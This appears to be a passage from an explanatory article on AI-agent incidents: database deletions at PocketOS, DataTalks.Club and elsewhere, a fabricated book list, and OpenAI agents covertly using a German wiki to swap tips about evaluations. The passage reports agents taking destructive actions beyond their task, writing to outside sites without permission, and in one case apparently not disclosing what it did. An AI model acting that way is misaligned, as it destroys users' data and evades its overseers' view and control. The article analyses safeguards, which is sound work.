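In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but that its setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Mondaq says that every token had full permissions. Railway has a reason to prefer its own version, though that version also reflects somewhat poorly on the company. Both accounts say that the token in this incident could delete production storage, and Mondaq adds that PocketOS had created it only to manage website domains.

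Railway also had a staging feature that would probably have helped. People normally make changes in Railway's dashboard, where they can review a batch of changes before any take effect and can recover a deleted volume for 48 hours. The agent instead used Railway's programming interface, which is built for scripts, and there deletion was immediate and could not be undone.

#### Was the data lost?

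Reports disagree about the outcome. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data-security company Cyera, write that PocketOS relied partly on a three-month-old backup to recover and permanently lost some recent data. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, also reports "significant data loss".

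Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. The same week, Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS's founder had confirmed the recovery, which was apparently complete.

The order of events explains most of the disagreement. The deletion also removed the volume's ordinary backups from view, and Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover anything. The three-month-old copy was then the best one PocketOS had. But Railway also keeps offsite backups for disasters, and it restored the data within days. The early reports were accurate about what PocketOS could reach at the time, but the later ones are better evidence of what it ultimately lost. Service was still interrupted. OECD gives an outage of 30 hours, and Halamish and Tokarev say recovery took more than two days.

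Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now also delays the removal of backups. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, arguing that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That seems too strong, because the tools limit only what an agent can do through that server, and the PocketOS agent found a token on disk and sent its own command.

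### Three other deletions

#### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, describes a similar accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases according to a written description. Claude advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

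Grigorev caught the first mistake in a preview. Terraform's state file, its record of what already exists, was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform listed many resources to create, although most were already running. Grigorev stopped the job when he saw the list, but it had already created a few duplicates.

During the clean-up, Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates and then gave it the old state file for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform, and ran a command to destroy everything listed in it. Grigorev let the command run because it sounded logical to use Terraform to remove duplicates that Terraform had created. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups.

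Amazon's staff found a copy that wasn't visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now runs every destructive command personally and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control. An automated job restores a backup every night and checks that the database can answer a query.

#### A live database used as a scratch copy

*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about an incident in July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to fix problems on its own. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties before using, but the agent gave it the address of the live database, so the command emptied that instead.

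The command reset all 22 tables, erasing users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Unlike the agent at Replit, this one stopped and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered only part of the content from backups and other sources and had to rebuild the rest. The case shows that even a dry run can destroy data if a command meant only for comparison uses the wrong address.

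#### The missing television season

The third case may not have involved an agent's mistake. In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* until 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

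The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's explanation changed during the day. The channel first said it knew nothing about an AI. Its programme director then said that no agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was a failed backup. Later, TV4 blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. These statements don't rule out that a person told an AI tool to do something careless, but nobody has published enough information to establish whether that happened.

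The lost edit was a draft, so viewers never saw a mistake, but one source estimated the loss at several hundred days' work. Keeping a draft from the public does not protect it from being lost. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could start the edit again.

### Text that reached readers

#### The summer reading list

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which didn't exist. The list attributed the nonexistent books to real authors. For example, it credited Isabel Allende with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. A freelance writer had produced the list with AI and told 404 Media that he hadn't checked it. A syndication company, which sells ready-made articles to newspapers, then supplied the supplement.

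The writer, the syndicator and the newspapers therefore each had the text while it was still a draft, and none of them stopped it. The Sun-Times said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. Each organisation in the chain could assume that another had checked the text.

An automatic format check would have passed the list because every entry had a title, an author and a plausible summary. Looking up 15 titles in a library catalogue would have taken a few minutes. The Sun-Times could remove the supplement from its digital edition, but it couldn't recall the printed copies.

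An error also got past the safeguards at The Daily Beast, a news site, when it experimented with AI-written news summaries, according to *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026).

#### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in a decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began editing it without being asked, using it as a message board to exchange tips about tasks OpenAI was evaluating them on.

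Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. ICTbusiness reports nearly 17,000 edits by agents and about 18,000 posts. The activity began in May and fell sharply after June, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). The wiki published edits without review, so volunteers could act only once the edits were live. Moderators began deleting pages in June.

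OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it on 4 September. Its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026), called the episode a case of misalignment (an AI system failing to follow human intentions) "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for disclosing such incidents and promised a framework. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. Nolan reports that OpenAI denied its lawyers had done so. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from the company but wouldn't say when.

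A review queue would have kept the posts off the wiki's public pages, but somebody would have had to review them. Reading 17,000 edits at one minute each would take 283 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work, and the site had needed almost no such work before. Limiting how many edits a new account can make would have helped the volunteers more.

Draft-by-default also assumes that the agent is working on its owner's content with tools the owner chose. Here the agents wrote to somebody else's site, so a draft rule in OpenAI's software would have protected the wiki only if it covered every way the agents could write to the internet.

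The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported a milder case in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), it found unapproved edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated, but the edits were not on pages that general readers see. Readers didn't see them because of where the agents wrote, so this is not evidence that a review queue caught anything.

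### Which controls would have helped

These judgements are estimates, since nobody can rerun the incidents with different settings.

| Case | A draft or separate copy | A narrower permission | A backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have contained the deletion | Would have stopped it | Restored the data |
| PocketOS | Existed, but the token reached past it | Would have stopped it | Restored the data after an outage |
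| DataTalks.Club | A separate setup would have contained it | Would have stopped it | Restored the data, from a copy only Amazon could see |
| July database | A test database would have contained it | Would have stopped it | Restored part of the content |
| *The Challenge* | No help, because the edit was already unpublished | Would have stopped it, if an agent was responsible | Failed |
| Reading list | Existed, but nobody checked the titles | A required approval would have helped only if the approver checked | Couldn't recall the printed copies |
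| German wiki | A queue would have helped if somebody could run it | A block on outside writes would have stopped it | Could restore pages, but only after publication |

Permissions look effective in this table partly because most of the cases are deletions, and none of the agents needed the right to delete a production database for its assigned job. Restricting permissions would not stop the kettle agent from falsely writing "14-day returns", because it needs the same permission to write descriptions.

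The recoveries also depended on copies that the agent couldn't delete. At Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the owner at first had good reason to think the data was gone, but it was recovered from a copy the provider had kept. Wbcom's agent did much less damage, deleting the images from ten posts, but a shop without a spare copy of its media library could have more trouble restoring those images than PocketOS had restoring its database.

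### What incident reports can and can't measure

The seven incidents collected here can show that a failure is possible and how it happened. The PocketOS incident alone proves that an agent working in staging can delete live data. We can't estimate how often such failures happen from these incidents, because nobody knows how many similar jobs ended without trouble.

The records also overrepresent sudden, visible damage such as a missing database. Someone who eventually corrects a wrong returns period may not know or care that an AI wrote it. The most common kind of publishing error could therefore be nearly absent from the records.

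The records contain mistakes. The OECD's monitor publishes summaries labelled as AI-generated, and it has several entries for the German wiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates their start to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines them with a separate attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Someone counting entries could record one incident three times, in three different years.

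Early reports of an incident also tend to keep circulating after they are corrected. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says that Grigorev lost the data, although Grigorev's account says it was recovered. Leaving out the recovery makes backups look less effective than they were.

#### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest count comes from Halamish and Tokarev at Cyera. They collected 7,246 incident records from September 2023 to May 2026, using the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, research, the security press and online discussions. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned, filtered and grouped the records, and the research team reviewed and adjusted the results. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, they say, an autonomous AI caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

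*The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series promoting the launch of Cyera's Agent Guardian product. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in a high count. That doesn't make the count wrong, but it is a reason to examine how Cyera arrived at it.

The selection step matters most, because it removed about 95% of the records. If the process wrongly rejected one in every 100 of the 6,902 discarded records, it missed 69 cases. It may also have wrongly included some cases, since some of the examples rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. The sources include the OECD's trackers, where one event can have several entries. Duplicates with different titles and dates are hard to recognise, so some may remain even though Halamish and Tokarev call their records unique.

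The totals are also hard to reconcile. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some incidents may belong to two categories, or the categories may cover a different subset. The 188 incidents are also described in two ways, as cases without an attacker and as cases involving companies' production environments.

The PocketOS incident is a small check on the review's accuracy. Halamish and Tokarev described the loss as permanent in an account published on 28 May, about a month after Railway reported a full recovery.

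Even if the count of 188 incidents were perfect, drafts could not have contained all of them. Real-world damage includes 65 deletions, but also 30 disruptions of services or physical systems, such as stalled robotaxis, and 19 financial losses, such as runaway computing bills. Only 23 incidents are silent failures of data, the group most like the kettle's false returns period. Halamish and Tokarev think leaked secrets and poor access controls are especially underreported. Silent failures probably are too.

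They also found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to wider use of coding agents. Growing press attention could also have increased reports without any rise in accidents. The figures can't show whether each job became riskier without a count of the jobs agents did.
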